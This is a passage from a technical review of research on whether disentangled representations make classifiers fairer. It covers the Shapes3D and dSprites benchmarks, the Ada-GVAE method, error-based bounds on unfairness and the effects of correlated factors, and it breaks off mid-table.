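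This holds even if r_y is a poor record of y. Suppose cubes and cylinders are confused in the shape slot in 20% of images, whatever the wall colour. The classifier will make mistakes equally often for every wall colour, so it also satisfies equalized odds. With an entangled code, the mistakes may depend on the wall colour. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the best classifier on a disentangled code may be less accurate than the best one on the original image.

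The argument requires y and s to be independent. If cubes appeared more often in front of red walls, r_s would contain information about shape, and the best classifier would use it whenever r_y left some doubt. The representation must also keep wall colour out of r_y. If r_y contains even a trace of it, a classifier that uses only r_y can still depend on wall colour.

Finally, the classifier has to learn from a limited sample to ignore r_s. In 100 training images, cubes may happen to appear in front of red walls more often than in front of other walls. A classifier that learns this chance pattern will give some weight to wall colour, even though the code keeps wall colour in a separate slot.

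### Why the type of classifier matters

For some classifiers, separating the factors makes no difference. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood, with no further constraint, makes the same predictions from a disentangled code as from a linearly entangled one, which is the same code after an invertible linear transformation.

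The code from earlier that stores the sum and difference of two factors shows why. Let u be the shape value and v the wall colour value, and suppose that training on the disentangled code yields the score au + bv. On the entangled code, the weights (a + b)/2 for the sum and (a − b)/2 for the difference produce the same score:

((a + b)/2)(u + v) + ((a − b)/2)(u − v) = au + bv.

Both codes allow the same set of predictors, so training produces the same one. If chance variation in the sample makes b slightly different from 0, predictions depend on wall colour to the same extent with either code.

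Disentanglement helps when the predictor must also be sparse, meaning it can use only a few slots. A shape predictor needs one slot of the disentangled code but both slots of the entangled one. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in a simulation using linear regression with either a sparse penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, or a penalty that only shrinks them. The disentangled code with the sparse penalty gave the best predictions when only 5% of the factors mattered and training examples were very few. With more examples, all combinations of code and penalty performed about equally well. The simulation measured prediction error, not fairness, but removing the weight on irrelevant slots would also remove a route by which s can affect predictions.

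The fairness study used gradient-boosted trees, which are nonlinear and treat the two codes differently. Each split in a tree typically compares one slot with a threshold. If shape has its own slot, a few splits on that slot are enough to predict it. On the sum-and-difference code, the boundary between shapes runs diagonally across the two slots, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. Near the edges of the steps, the predicted shape can change with the wall colour. The benefit of disentanglement in that study may therefore depend partly on the classifier, and an unconstrained linear classifier might show less of it.

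### When the image determines the target

No representation can fix the problem in the counterexample, because the image, x, has lost information about y. In group 0, x is 0 whether y is 0 or 1. Locatello and colleagues concede in a footnote that properties such as disentanglement may not help in such cases.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 with probability a when x = 0 and with probability c when x = 1. With fair coins, its positive rate is a in group 0 and (a + c)/2 in group 1. These rates are equal only if a = c, in which case its output doesn't depend on x and is right half the time. Demographic parity thus reduces accuracy from 75% to 50%, even though the base rates are equal.

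If the image determines y, however, p(y | x) is always 0 or 1, so the best classifier makes no mistakes. Because y and s are independent, its predictions satisfy demographic parity, as in the earlier example of shapes and walls.

In the Shapes3D dataset, images do determine the factors. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained networks to predict all the factors and tested them on randomly held-out images. They report R², where 100 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Every network they trained from scratch on Shapes3D with factor labels scored 100.0.

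Compressing the image into a code lost very little. Schott and colleagues also trained a small network on the ten-number codes of β-VAEs, which scored 99.9. But they had used labels to choose the β-VAE's settings, and they trained the small network on the full training set. The fairness study included both good and bad settings, and its classifiers had only 10,000 labelled examples, about 2% of the images in Shapes3D.

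Schott and colleagues note that in dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so an image of either shape doesn't fully determine its rotation. A standard convolutional network scored 82.3 on dSprites, and 100.0 when the rotations were limited to less than 90 degrees.

This ambiguity can make predictions unfair when rotation is the target and shape is the sensitive attribute. Suppose a classifier always outputs the smallest angle that fits the image. Its outputs will be below 90 degrees for squares, below 180 degrees for ellipses, and across the full range for hearts. If all rotations are equally common, the unfairness score is 0.33. Unlike in the medical example, this unfairness can be removed without losing accuracy. The classifier can choose at random among the angles that fit, so that it predicts every angle equally often for every shape.

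### How the error rate limits unfairness

Real classifiers make errors even when the image determines y, but their error rate limits how unfair they can be. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the main step for two labels in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. In any group, the total variation distance between the distributions of predictions and true labels is at most the group's error rate.

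The same is true for any number of labels. Take any set of labels, such as "cube or cylinder". A prediction can fall in this set while the true label lies outside it only if the prediction is wrong. The share of predictions in the set can therefore exceed the share of true labels in it by at most the error rate. Total variation distance is the largest such excess over all possible sets, so

TV(p(ŷ | s), p(y | s)) ≤ p(ŷ ≠ y | s).

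When y and s are independent, y has the same distribution, p(y), in every group. The distribution of a classifier's predictions for each group differs from p(y) by at most its error rate on that group, so the predictions for two groups differ by at most the sum of their error rates. If a classifier is wrong for 3% of images with red walls and 5% of images with blue walls, the distance between its prediction distributions for the two wall colors is at most 0.08.

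The unfairness score compares each group with the overall distribution of predictions, which also lies within the overall error rate e of p(y). The distance for group s is therefore at most e plus that group's error rate. If all groups are equally common, averaging over them gives

unfairness(ŷ) ≤ 2e.

Because each group is part of the overall distribution, the limit for n groups is lower, at 2(1 − 1/n)e. With two groups, this equals the error rate. When the classifier in the medical example outputs the likelier label, its error rate is 25% and its unfairness score is 0.25, which is exactly the limit. For the ten wall colours in Shapes3D, the limit is 1.8e. A shape classifier with 99% accuracy can't score above 0.018, and a score of 0.18 requires an error rate of at least 10%.

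The errors behind any unfairness on Shapes3D can start in the encoder. Although the image is complete, the code can be missing information, as in the medical example. Suppose a heavily compressed code records the object's shape only when the wall is bright. The shape is then unknown for dark walls, so the best classifier on this code may produce different predictions for bright and dark walls.

The limit works in only one direction, because a classifier with many errors can still have a low unfairness score. Suppose a classifier mistakes 20% of cubes for cylinders and 20% of cylinders for cubes when the wall is red, but makes no mistakes when the wall is another color. Cubes and cylinders are equally common, so the errors cancel out and the unfairness score is 0, even though the classifier is less accurate for red walls and violates equalized odds.

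Disentanglement could reduce unfairness in two ways. It could make errors less dependent on the sensitive attribute, or it could make the classifier more accurate, which lowers the maximum possible unfairness. Locatello and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to be fairer, so isolating the effect of separation requires comparing representations that allow similar accuracy.

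## What the large benchmarks on shape images found

The argument for separate slots assumes an ideal code, but trained encoders vary widely in how close they come to one. Locatello and colleagues used this variation to test whether separation makes predictions fairer. If it does, unfairness should fall as disentanglement scores rise.

### Testing every pair of factors

The team reused the 12,600 encoders from their earlier benchmark, 1,800 for each of seven datasets. For each encoder, they trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the factors from the code. They chose trees over logistic regression, a linear method, because the trees were more accurate.

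No classifier received the sensitive attribute, so the same shape classifier can be used whether the sensitive attribute is wall colour, floor colour or any other. The study evaluated more than 90,000 classifiers.

A representation's unfairness score is an average over 30 pairs of target and sensitive attributes for Shapes3D, 20 for each version of dSprites, and six for Cars3D. Four of those six pairs include the car model, which has 183 values.

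### Unfair predictions from independent factors

On five of the seven datasets, the unfairness score reached 0.15 to 0.25 for the worst representations. A score of 0.20 means that, on average, a fifth of a group's predictions would need a different label to match the overall distribution. When the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, average unfairness can't exceed twice the average error rate, so the trees must be wrong at least 7.5% to 12.5% of the time to produce these scores.

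Other representations of the same images had much lower scores with the same type of classifier and the same number of labels, so the choice of encoder affects the score.

To see whether disentanglement explained the differences, Locatello and colleagues computed rank correlations between disentanglement scores and unfairness. A correlation of −1 means that ranking the models by disentanglement exactly reverses their ranking by unfairness, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. For every score except Modularity, higher disentanglement went with lower unfairness on all seven datasets. DCI Disentanglement had the strongest correlation, followed by MIG, BetaVAE, FactorVAE, SAP and Modularity.

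This order is surprising, because a classifier should benefit most when no slot mixes factors. Yet Modularity, which measures this, came last, while MIG, which mainly measures compactness, came second. One likely reason is that a nearly empty code can get a high Modularity score. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) reports median scores for each method. On SmallNORB, AnnealedVAE had the highest median Modularity of any method, 0.985, but the lowest median on all five other scores.

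Cars3D is weaker evidence for the correlation between disentanglement and fairness than the overall result suggests. One of the fairness study's reviewers at NeurIPS (2019) described the dataset as an apparent exception. The published paper counts Cars3D among the datasets where the correlation holds, but the models trained on it may differ too little in disentanglement for a clear test. All six unsupervised methods had a median BetaVAE score of 100%, so this score barely distinguishes them. Their median DCI Disentanglement scores were all low, between 0.14 and 0.28.

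### Comparing models with similar accuracy

More disentangled representations also led to more accurate classifiers, and more accurate classifiers were fairer. The correlation between disentanglement and unfairness could therefore be a by-product of accuracy. Locatello and colleagues asked whether the more disentangled of two representations is still fairer when both allow the same accuracy.

Two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, so the researchers compared each model with its five nearest neighbours, the models closest to it in average accuracy. They subtracted the neighbours' mean from the model's own score:

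adjusted score = score − (1/5) Σ_{i∈N} score_i,

where N is the set of five neighbours. They did this for the unfairness score and for each disentanglement score.

For example, a model might have a DCI Disentanglement score of 0.70 and an unfairness score of 0.06, while its neighbours, models of similar accuracy, average 0.60 and 0.08. Its adjusted scores are then +0.10 and −0.02, so it is both more disentangled and fairer than its neighbours. If most models follow this pattern, or are both less disentangled and less fair than their neighbours, a link between disentanglement and fairness remains that average accuracy doesn't explain.

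Subtracting the neighbours' scores could have left little but noise, so the researchers checked that the adjusted scores still measured disentanglement. Except for Modularity, the adjusted scores mostly correlated with one another and with the original scores. The researchers also took the Shapes3D model with the highest adjusted MIG and varied one slot at a time, and the factors appeared well separated in the decoded images.

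After the adjustment, higher disentanglement still tended to go with lower unfairness, but the correlations were weaker and some disappeared. The exceptions were on two datasets:

| Dataset | Link to lower unfairness remained | Link did not remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | DCI Disentanglement, MIG, SAP | BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity |
| SmallNORB | BetaVAE, FactorVAE | DCI Disentanglement, MIG, SAP, Modularity |

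After the adjustment, no score was still linked to fairness on both datasets. Even DCI Disentanglement, the best predictor before the adjustment, lost this link on SmallNORB, the only one of the seven datasets with photographs of physical objects. Four of the other five datasets are versions of dSprites, so they provide less independent support than four unrelated datasets would.

On Shapes3D, the failure of the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores may be another ceiling effect, because the median BetaVAE score was above 94% for five of the six unsupervised methods. The SmallNORB results are harder to explain. The adjusted scores there split into two groups, with DCI Disentanglement, MIG and SAP in one and BetaVAE and FactorVAE in the other. Scores correlated within each group but not well between them, so the groups no longer seem to measure the same property.

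Adjusting for accuracy also shifts the comparison towards how unevenly errors are spread across groups, because models with the same average error rate have nearly the same upper limit on unfairness. With ten equally common wall colours, one shape classifier might misclassify 10% of images for every colour, and another 55% for two colours and none for the other eight. The second has an error rate of 11%, similar to the first, but can be far less fair.

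However, the adjustment removes any fairness benefit that comes from higher accuracy, and someone choosing an encoder would care about the total effect. The adjusted correlation is more relevant to the narrower claim that separation makes errors depend less on the sensitive attribute. The evidence for that claim is mixed on the 3D datasets.

### Choosing the most accurate classifier

Disentanglement scores are of little use for finding a fair representation in practice because they require labels for every factor. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy could serve as a guide to fairness, since measuring it requires labels only for the target, which anyone training a classifier already has.

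For each trial, they drew a dataset, a random seed, a target and a sensitive attribute. They trained a classifier on each of the 36 encoders for that dataset and seed, which covered six methods at six penalty strengths each. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials.

If accuracy were unrelated to fairness, this figure would be about 50%. It measures how often the more accurate classifier is also fairer, but not by how much. Locatello and colleagues point out that the rule also needs a large pool of encoders of varying quality.

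They justify the rule by assuming that disentanglement makes classifiers both more accurate and fairer, and that nothing else affects both accuracy and fairness. High accuracy would then be a sign of a disentangled representation, and so of a fairer classifier. The published paper includes a causal graph of this reasoning, which a NeurIPS reviewer suggested. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement is probably not the only common cause, so the rule is not guaranteed to beat a random choice.

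The graph also omits a direct effect of accuracy on fairness. When the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, a classifier with few errors can't be very unfair. The most accurate candidate would therefore tend to be fairer even if disentanglement had no effect. The 84.2% result is a good reason to prefer accurate classifiers on data like these, but it is weak evidence for disentanglement. The direct effect depends on equal base rates, which the loan example did not have.

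The 2019 paper concludes that disentangled representations allow fairer classifiers "regardless of their accuracy". Locatello, who co-wrote it, is more cautious in his 2021 thesis, writing only that they "might help".

### What a correlation across models can show

Locatello and colleagues warn that their correlations depend on which models they included, and that other methods or settings could produce a different relationship. For example, if a strong penalty removes the information from a model's code, the code scores low on MIG and SAP but gives almost perfectly fair predictions. In a pool with many such models, low disentanglement could go with low unfairness.

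The penalty strength is also a possible common cause, because it changes both how well the factors separate and how much the code retains about the image. The correlations pool all 1,800 models for a dataset, so they mix differences between methods, penalty strengths and seeds. A stricter test would compare only the 50 models that share a method and penalty strength but differ in their seed. Better still, researchers could take one disentangled code, rotate its slots to mix the factors, and train new trees on the result. The rotated code would contain the same information, so any rise in unfairness would come from the mixing.

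In their extended benchmark paper, Locatello and colleagues (2020) similarly question whether earlier methods such as β-VAE had done well on practical tasks because of disentanglement. But they expected fairness to benefit more than ordinary prediction, since fairness depends directly on keeping factors apart.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If the unfairness scores of 1,800 models ranged only from 0.010 to 0.012, the correlation could still be −1, but choosing the most disentangled model would hardly reduce unfairness. This is less of a concern in the 2019 study, where the scores varied widely. A bigger concern is that the scores are averaged over pairs of target and sensitive attributes, so a representation can have a low average score and still produce unfair predictions for the one pair that matters in an application.

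### Learning from pairs of images

The 2019 study left two practical problems unsolved. Unsupervised training can't guarantee a disentangled code, and choosing a good model usually requires labels. Locatello and colleagues addressed both in 2020 by training on pairs of images that share some factors. In two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm, for example, one joint may have moved while the lighting, the background and the other joints stayed the same. Nobody has to record which factors changed or how many.

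Pairs of images help a method distinguish between codes that fit single images equally well. If two images differ only in wall colour, one slot changes in a disentangled code, but both slots change in the code that stores the sum and difference of shape and wall colour. A method that looks for codes in which few slots change would choose the disentangled one, even without labels for shape or colour.

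The study proves that this works under certain conditions. The factors must be continuous and independent, and the mapping from factors to images must be smooth and invertible. The number of factors that change must be known, and there must be an unlimited supply of pairs. For every factor, there must also be some chance of drawing two pairs whose sets of shared factors overlap in that factor alone. Any model of the assumed form that reproduces the distribution of pairs then has exactly one slot for each factor. The order and scale of the slots are arbitrary, but this does not affect fairness.

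The last condition lets the proof isolate single factors. Suppose the images vary in shape, size and wall colour. Pairs that share shape and size show that one block of the code holds those two factors, separate from wall colour. Pairs that share shape and wall colour define another block. Only shape is in both blocks, so it must have its own part of the code.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility theorem, which concerns images drawn independently. It also doesn't strictly cover the shape datasets, because their factors are discrete and, if pairs from Shapes3D differ in just one of six factors, any two sets of shared factors overlap in at least four. Comparing more than two kinds of pairs would reduce the overlap, so this second problem can probably be fixed. Locatello and colleagues concede that the conditions may not hold in practice and use the proof to guide the design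 of an algorithm.

### How Ada-GVAE finds the shared slots

The algorithm, called Ada-GVAE (adaptive group variational autoencoder), is a small modification of β-VAE. The encoder processes both images and outputs a bell curve for each slot, as usual. For slot i, the algorithm then measures how different the two curves are:

δ_i = KL(q(z_i|x₁) ‖ q(z_i|x₂)).

A small δ_i suggests that the images share whatever the slot represents. The cut-off is halfway between the largest and smallest values:

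τ = ½(max_i δ_i + min_i δ_i).

With four slots and differences of 0.1, 0.3, 5.9 and 0.2, the cut-off is 3.0. The algorithm treats slots 1, 2 and 4 as shared and slot 3 as changed.

In each shared slot, it replaces both curves with a single one that has the average of the two means and the average of the two variances. The changed slots keep their separate curves. If q̃ denotes the distributions after this step, training maximises

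E_{q̃(z|x₁)}[log p(x₁|z)] + E_{q̃(z|x₂)}[log p(x₂|z)] − β KL(q̃(z|x₁) ‖ p(z)) − β KL(q̃(z|x₂) ‖ p(z)).

This is the β-VAE objective for each image, added together.

The averaging encourages separation. Suppose the pair in the example differs only in wall colour, which affects slot 3 strongly and slot 2 slightly. Averaging slot 2 erases the slight difference, so the decoder loses some information about both walls and reconstructs them less accurately. Training can avoid this by moving all the information about wall colour into slot 3.

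The cut-off is a rule of thumb that assumes at least one factor stayed the same. It always classifies slots correctly when the encoder is already disentangled, but it can misclassify them early in training. Locatello and colleagues report that it worked surprisingly well.

They trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets, including the photographed version of MPI3D, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The table shows median scores when the number of factors that could change varied at random from pair to pair. The unsupervised figure for each dataset and score is the highest median among the six methods.

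| Dataset | DCI Disentanglement, best unsupervised | DCI Disentanglement, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

On Shapes3D, the typical Ada-GVAE code is close to the ideal assumed in the fairness argument. The gains are much smaller on SmallNORB, and on MPI3D they depend on which score is used. Photographs seem harder to disentangle than renderings, even when the model is trained on pairs of images.

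Ada-GVAE worked best when only one factor changed between the images. As more factors changed, its results came closer to those of an ordinary β-VAE. Labeling the factor that had changed generally helped if it was the only one, but when other factors had also changed, the incomplete labels harmed the original GVAE, which treats them as complete.

### Fairer models without sensitive labels

Locatello and colleagues repeated the 2019 fairness experiment with the new encoders, using the same type of classifier and the same unfairness score. They chose among the trained models using the reconstruction loss on pairs, which measures how badly the decoder redraws the two images after the averaging step. This loss requires no factor labels, and it correlated with unfairness as strongly as the disentanglement scores did.

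Reconstruction error did not reliably indicate disentanglement in unsupervised models. It is more informative for models trained on pairs of images, because the averaging step makes reconstructions worse when a code is entangled.

When the researchers chose Ada-GVAE models by this loss, the classifiers were fairer than those from unsupervised models chosen by accuracy. This comparison changed both the training data and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used pairs of images that differed in at most one factor, the easiest case for Ada-GVAE. Models with a lower loss also tended to be more accurate, so part of the fairness gain may again be due to fewer errors.

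The paper is inconsistent about which labels the earlier selection rule needs. It says that choosing by accuracy requires knowing the sensitive variable, but a few lines later it says that the new method avoids the need for the target variable. The 2019 procedure needs target labels for selection because it ranks classifiers by how accurately they predict the target. It uses the sensitive attribute only afterwards, to measure unfairness. Locatello's thesis corrects the first passage to "target variable".

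Neither rule needs sensitive labels. The advantage of the 2020 rule is that a team can choose an encoder before anyone decides what to predict, but the team needs suitable pairs, which may be hard to find for social attributes. Two photographs of the same person can differ in pose and lighting, while the person's ethnicity and many other features of the face stay the same. Such pairs could help separate pose from identity, but they can't help separate ethnicity from the other features that never change. The proof excludes this case because it requires every factor to change in some pairs.

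The same study trained classifiers with one factor fixed and tested them only on other values of that factor. For example, a shape classifier trained only on red objects was tested on objects of other colours. The study repeated this ten times for each target on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test set but well above that of a classifier that ignores the image, and more disentangled codes tended to give higher accuracy. The experiment resembles deploying a model on a group missing from its training data, although it measured accuracy rather than unfairness.

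In all these experiments, the factors were independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tests Ada-GVAE without that assumption.

### Later studies with the same unfairness score

The 2019 study used only variational autoencoders, so its results might have been specific to them. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2021) applied the unfairness score to codes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network can't tell apart from real ones.

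They trained a standard GAN, StyleGAN 2, without a penalty for entanglement. They then searched its internal codes for ten perpendicular directions, each of which should change the image in a different way. A GAN has no encoder, so they trained one on 500,000 generated images to recover an image's position along each direction. They used the ten positions as the representation.

On Cars3D and Shapes3D, the unfairness scores were in a similar range to the autoencoders' but varied less between training runs. On average, the autoencoders were slightly fairer on Shapes3D and slightly less fair on Cars3D. These comparisons are approximate because Khrulkov and colleagues had to estimate the autoencoders' scores from the plots that Locatello and colleagues had published.

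The GAN codes were also about as disentangled as the autoencoder codes. Their average MIG ranged from 0.10 to 0.14 on Cars3D and from 0.16 to 0.40 on Shapes3D, depending on how the researchers found the directions. The GAN and autoencoder codes were similar in both disentanglement and unfairness, which fits the 2019 result. However, Khrulkov and colleagues did not test whether the more disentangled GAN codes were fairer.

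Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) provide a more direct replication on dSprites in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*. They trained β-VAEs with five penalty strengths and five code lengths, from 2 to 32 slots, and also used gradient-boosted trees with 10,000 labelled examples. Unfairness correlated at −0.80 with the FactorVAE score, −0.75 with the BetaVAE score and −0.66 with MIG.

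The direction agrees with the 2019 study, but the order of the scores doesn't, since MIG had been ahead of the other two. Locatello and colleagues had warned that a different score could rank first in a different pool of models. Holtz and colleagues did not include DCI Disentanglement or adjust for accuracy. The lack of adjustment probably matters a great deal in their pool. A code with only two slots can't easily represent all the factors of dSprites, so its classifiers are likely to make many errors, and those errors make unfairness possible.

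The paper's main contribution is a score that needs no factor labels. It compares how the decoders' internal activity develops across several copies of a model, each trained from a different random starting point. The idea is that settings which lead to disentangled codes also lead to similar training histories. The score correlated with unfairness at −0.72, about as strongly as the scores that require labels.

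It could therefore help a team without factor labels choose a penalty strength and a code length. But it rates a setting, not the individual models trained with it. Because the random seed also has a large effect on disentanglement, a team could find a good setting and still end up with a poorly disentangled model.

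## What happens when the sensitive and target factors are correlated

In every experiment so far, knowing one factor did not help predict another. Data about people rarely have this property, especially where fairness is a concern. Lenders worry about ethnicity, and employers about gender, largely because these attributes correlate with outcomes in past records. If attribute and outcome were independent, an accurate classifier would already come close to demographic parity.

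In *Is Independence all you need?* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained thousands of encoders on shape images with deliberately correlated factors. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021 as *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) had already used a version of dSprites with correlated factors, but its method learns from labels for the sensitive attributes.

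Träuble and colleagues give foot length and body height as an example. Tall people tend to have longer feet, but the two properties are distinct, since some tall people have small feet. A disentangled code would store each property in its own slot, and the two slots would be correlated across people. A standard VAE penalises this correlation because its prior treats the slots as independent. It can avoid the penalty by storing overall size in one slot and foot length relative to height in the other. If foot length is the target and height is the sensitive attribute, a classifier then needs both slots, and both depend on height.

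### Why the best-fitting model mixes correlated factors

Proposition 1 of the paper makes this precise. Let c be the true factors, with distribution p*(c), and let z be the code, with prior p(z). The proposition assumes that the factors are correlated but the prior is not:

p*(c) ≠ p*(c₁) ⋯ p*(c_n), while p(z) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_n).

Under this assumption, only an entangled model can maximize E_{p*(x)}[log p_θ(x)], the average log-probability that the model gives to real images. A model is entangled here if at least one slot depends on more than one factor, or if several slots depend on the same factor.

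The proof compares two distributions of factors, the true one and the one that the model implies. A model's average log-probability falls short of the maximum by KL(p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)). If each image determines its factors, this shortfall equals

KL(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)),

where p_θ(c) is the distribution of factors implied by the model. In a disentangled model, each slot corresponds to one factor, so independent slots imply independent factors. The true factors are correlated, so the two distributions differ and the shortfall is positive. An entangled model can transform the correlated factors into independent slots and bring the shortfall to zero.

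Under the earlier impossibility theorem, disentangled and entangled codes fit the data equally well. When the factors are correlated, the disentangled code fits worse, so better optimisation and more data make a model less likely to learn it.

The disadvantage grows with the strength of the correlation. For two factors that follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the best disentangled model has a disadvantage of −½ ln(1 − ρ²) per image. This is 0.51 for a correlation of 0.8 but only 0.02 for a correlation of 0.2, so a model gains little by mixing the factors when the correlation is weak.

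The proposition allows some slots to be unmixed. One slot could store foot length alone, and the other could store the part of height that foot length doesn't predict. These slots are also independent, and a classifier for foot length would need only the first. But a model could just as well store height alone and mix the two factors in the other slot, and the training objective doesn't favour the version that suits a particular target.

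The proof also assumes continuous factors, a smooth and invertible mapping between factors and code, and a fixed prior with independent slots. It would not apply to a model that learned a correlated prior. Real VAEs don't reach the maximum either, so experiments are needed to show whether they mix correlated factors in practice.

### Correlations in the shape datasets

Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of factors at a time and sampled the others uniformly. In one version of Shapes3D, they made larger objects appear at larger camera angles (azimuth). In two others, they linked object colour to size and to camera angle, respectively. In dSprites they linked rotation to horizontal position, and in the photographed version of MPI3D they linked the two joints of the robot arm.

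If both factors run from 0 to 1, the most common combinations lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The frequency falls off on both sides like a bell curve:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₂ − c₁)² / 2σ²).

The correlation gets stronger as the width σ of this band shrinks. At σ = 0.7, the smallest object at the largest angle is about 36% as common as a combination on the diagonal. At σ = 0.4 this falls to about 4%, and at σ = 0.2 to about four in a million.

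The study trained 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 used the six unsupervised methods from the earlier benchmarks, with six penalty strengths and five seeds for each dataset and correlation strength. The other 1,380 learned from pairs of images.

To measure how strongly a code mixes two factors, the researchers used tree importances, as DCI Disentanglement does. They treated each importance as the strength of a link between a slot and a factor, and removed the links from weakest to strongest. The pairwise entanglement score is the threshold at which the two factors stop being connected. If one slot has an importance of 0.5 for size and 0.4 for camera angle, and no other slots connect the two factors, their score is 0.4.

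The table shows the mean score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and camera angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D, colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
| Shapes3D, colour and camera angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |
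| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D, two arm joints | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

On Shapes3D, the score for size and camera angle rises almost fivefold, while the other pairs barely change. At σ = 0.7, that score is only slightly higher than the others, which fits the small disadvantage the theory predicts for weak correlations.

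The increases on dSprites and MPI3D are much smaller, though the dSprites result depends on the measure. When the researchers used mutual information instead of tree importances, the dSprites score rose from 0.14 to 0.34. On MPI3D, the score rose only from 0.49 to 0.54. The two joints already shared slots when they were uncorrelated, so there was less separation to lose.

Methods that separate factors well on independent data offered no protection against correlation. β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between slots, scored 0.05 on uncorrelated Shapes3D images and 0.41 at the strongest correlation. AnnealedVAE's score rose from 0.11 to 0.32. In the model with the highest DCI score at σ = 0.2, one slot changed size and camera angle together along the diagonal, and another changed them in opposite directions, as in the sum-and-difference code.

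Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the usual disentanglement scores as the correlation grew, whether they computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images. This is partly because the scores are averages, and one badly mixed pair of factors among the 15 in Shapes3D has little effect on the mean. When they recomputed the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI clearly tracked the mixing. Someone choosing an encoder by its overall score could therefore pick one that mixes the target and the sensitive attribute.

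### Why the rise in unfairness is hard to interpret

Unfairness also rose with the correlation on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, though the paper shows this only in plots, without exact values. The classifier predicts one of the two correlated factors, and the other serves as the sensitive attribute. According to the appendix, the score is the demographic parity score for this one pair, whereas Locatello and colleagues averaged over all pairs. But the main text describes a variant based on mutual information between slots and factors, so the exact calculation is unclear.

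More seriously, the paper doesn't specify whether the sensitive and target factors were correlated in the test images for this score. If they were, the base rates differed between groups, so even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity, as in the loan example.

Suppose half the objects are large and half are small, and the camera points right in half the images and left in the other half. In 90% of images, a large object appears with a right-pointing camera or a small object with a left-pointing one. A perfect classifier for the camera angle then outputs "right" for 90% of large objects and 10% of small ones. Both rates differ from the overall rate of 50% by 40 percentage points, so the unfairness score is 0.40. The same classifier would score 0 on test images where size and camera angle are independent.

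Some models trained on image pairs reached an unfairness score of zero, which is some evidence that the sensitive and target factors were uncorrelated in the test images, because an accurate classifier couldn't score zero on strongly correlated ones. But the paper doesn't report which correlation strength those scores came from. If the factors were correlated in the labelled examples used to train the classifier, it could learn to use the sensitive factor, and its predictions would still depend on that factor when tested on uncorrelated images.

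The rise in unfairness is therefore consistent with harm from entangled codes, but the correlation in the labels could account for some of it. Comparing encoders at the same σ is more informative, because the labels are equally correlated for both. Träuble and colleagues make this comparison when they test their two repairs.

### Correcting a code after training

The first repair, called fast adaptation, starts with a trained encoder and a few labelled images. It uses the tree importances to find the two slots that carry the correlated factors, fits a regression that predicts the true factor values from these slots, and replaces the slots with the predictions. For a sum-and-difference code, the regression only has to learn to add and subtract.

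With 100 labels (about 0.02% of Shapes3D), a linear regression lowered the mean entanglement score for size and camera angle from 0.38 to 0.17. The other pairs have a score of about 0.09, so the correction removed most of the excess entanglement.

It works partly because the encoders can handle combinations of factors absent from their training data. Träuble and colleagues tested the model with the highest DCI score on images such as a large object at a small camera angle, which had zero probability in training. The encoder placed these images by extending the existing pattern, and the decoder reconstructed them correctly. The code had kept the information about both factors but arranged it along the wrong axes.

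A linear correction fails if the two factors are spread over more than two slots or mixed with others, or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour. For these cases, the researchers tried a small neural network with 1,000 labels from images in which the factors were independent. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and camera angle. For size and camera angle, it fell from 0.37 to 0.26, a smaller improvement than linear regression achieved with a tenth of the labels.

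Both versions of the correction need labels for the sensitive attribute, if only a few, so a lender that keeps no record of ethnicity can't use them. A lender would also have to know which attribute to correct for. And if all the factors are already entangled, the correction has little effect.

### Training on pairs from correlated data

The second repair is Ada-GVAE, which averages the slots that seem to match between two images. In these experiments, the images in each pair differed in exactly one factor.

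Such pairs counteract the incentive to mix size and camera angle in the code. The two are correlated across the dataset, but within a pair one can change while the other stays the same, so the objective still favours a code in which only one slot changes.

Träuble and colleagues tested three ways of making the pairs:

| How the changed factor gets its new value | Situation it represents | Models |
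|---|---|---|
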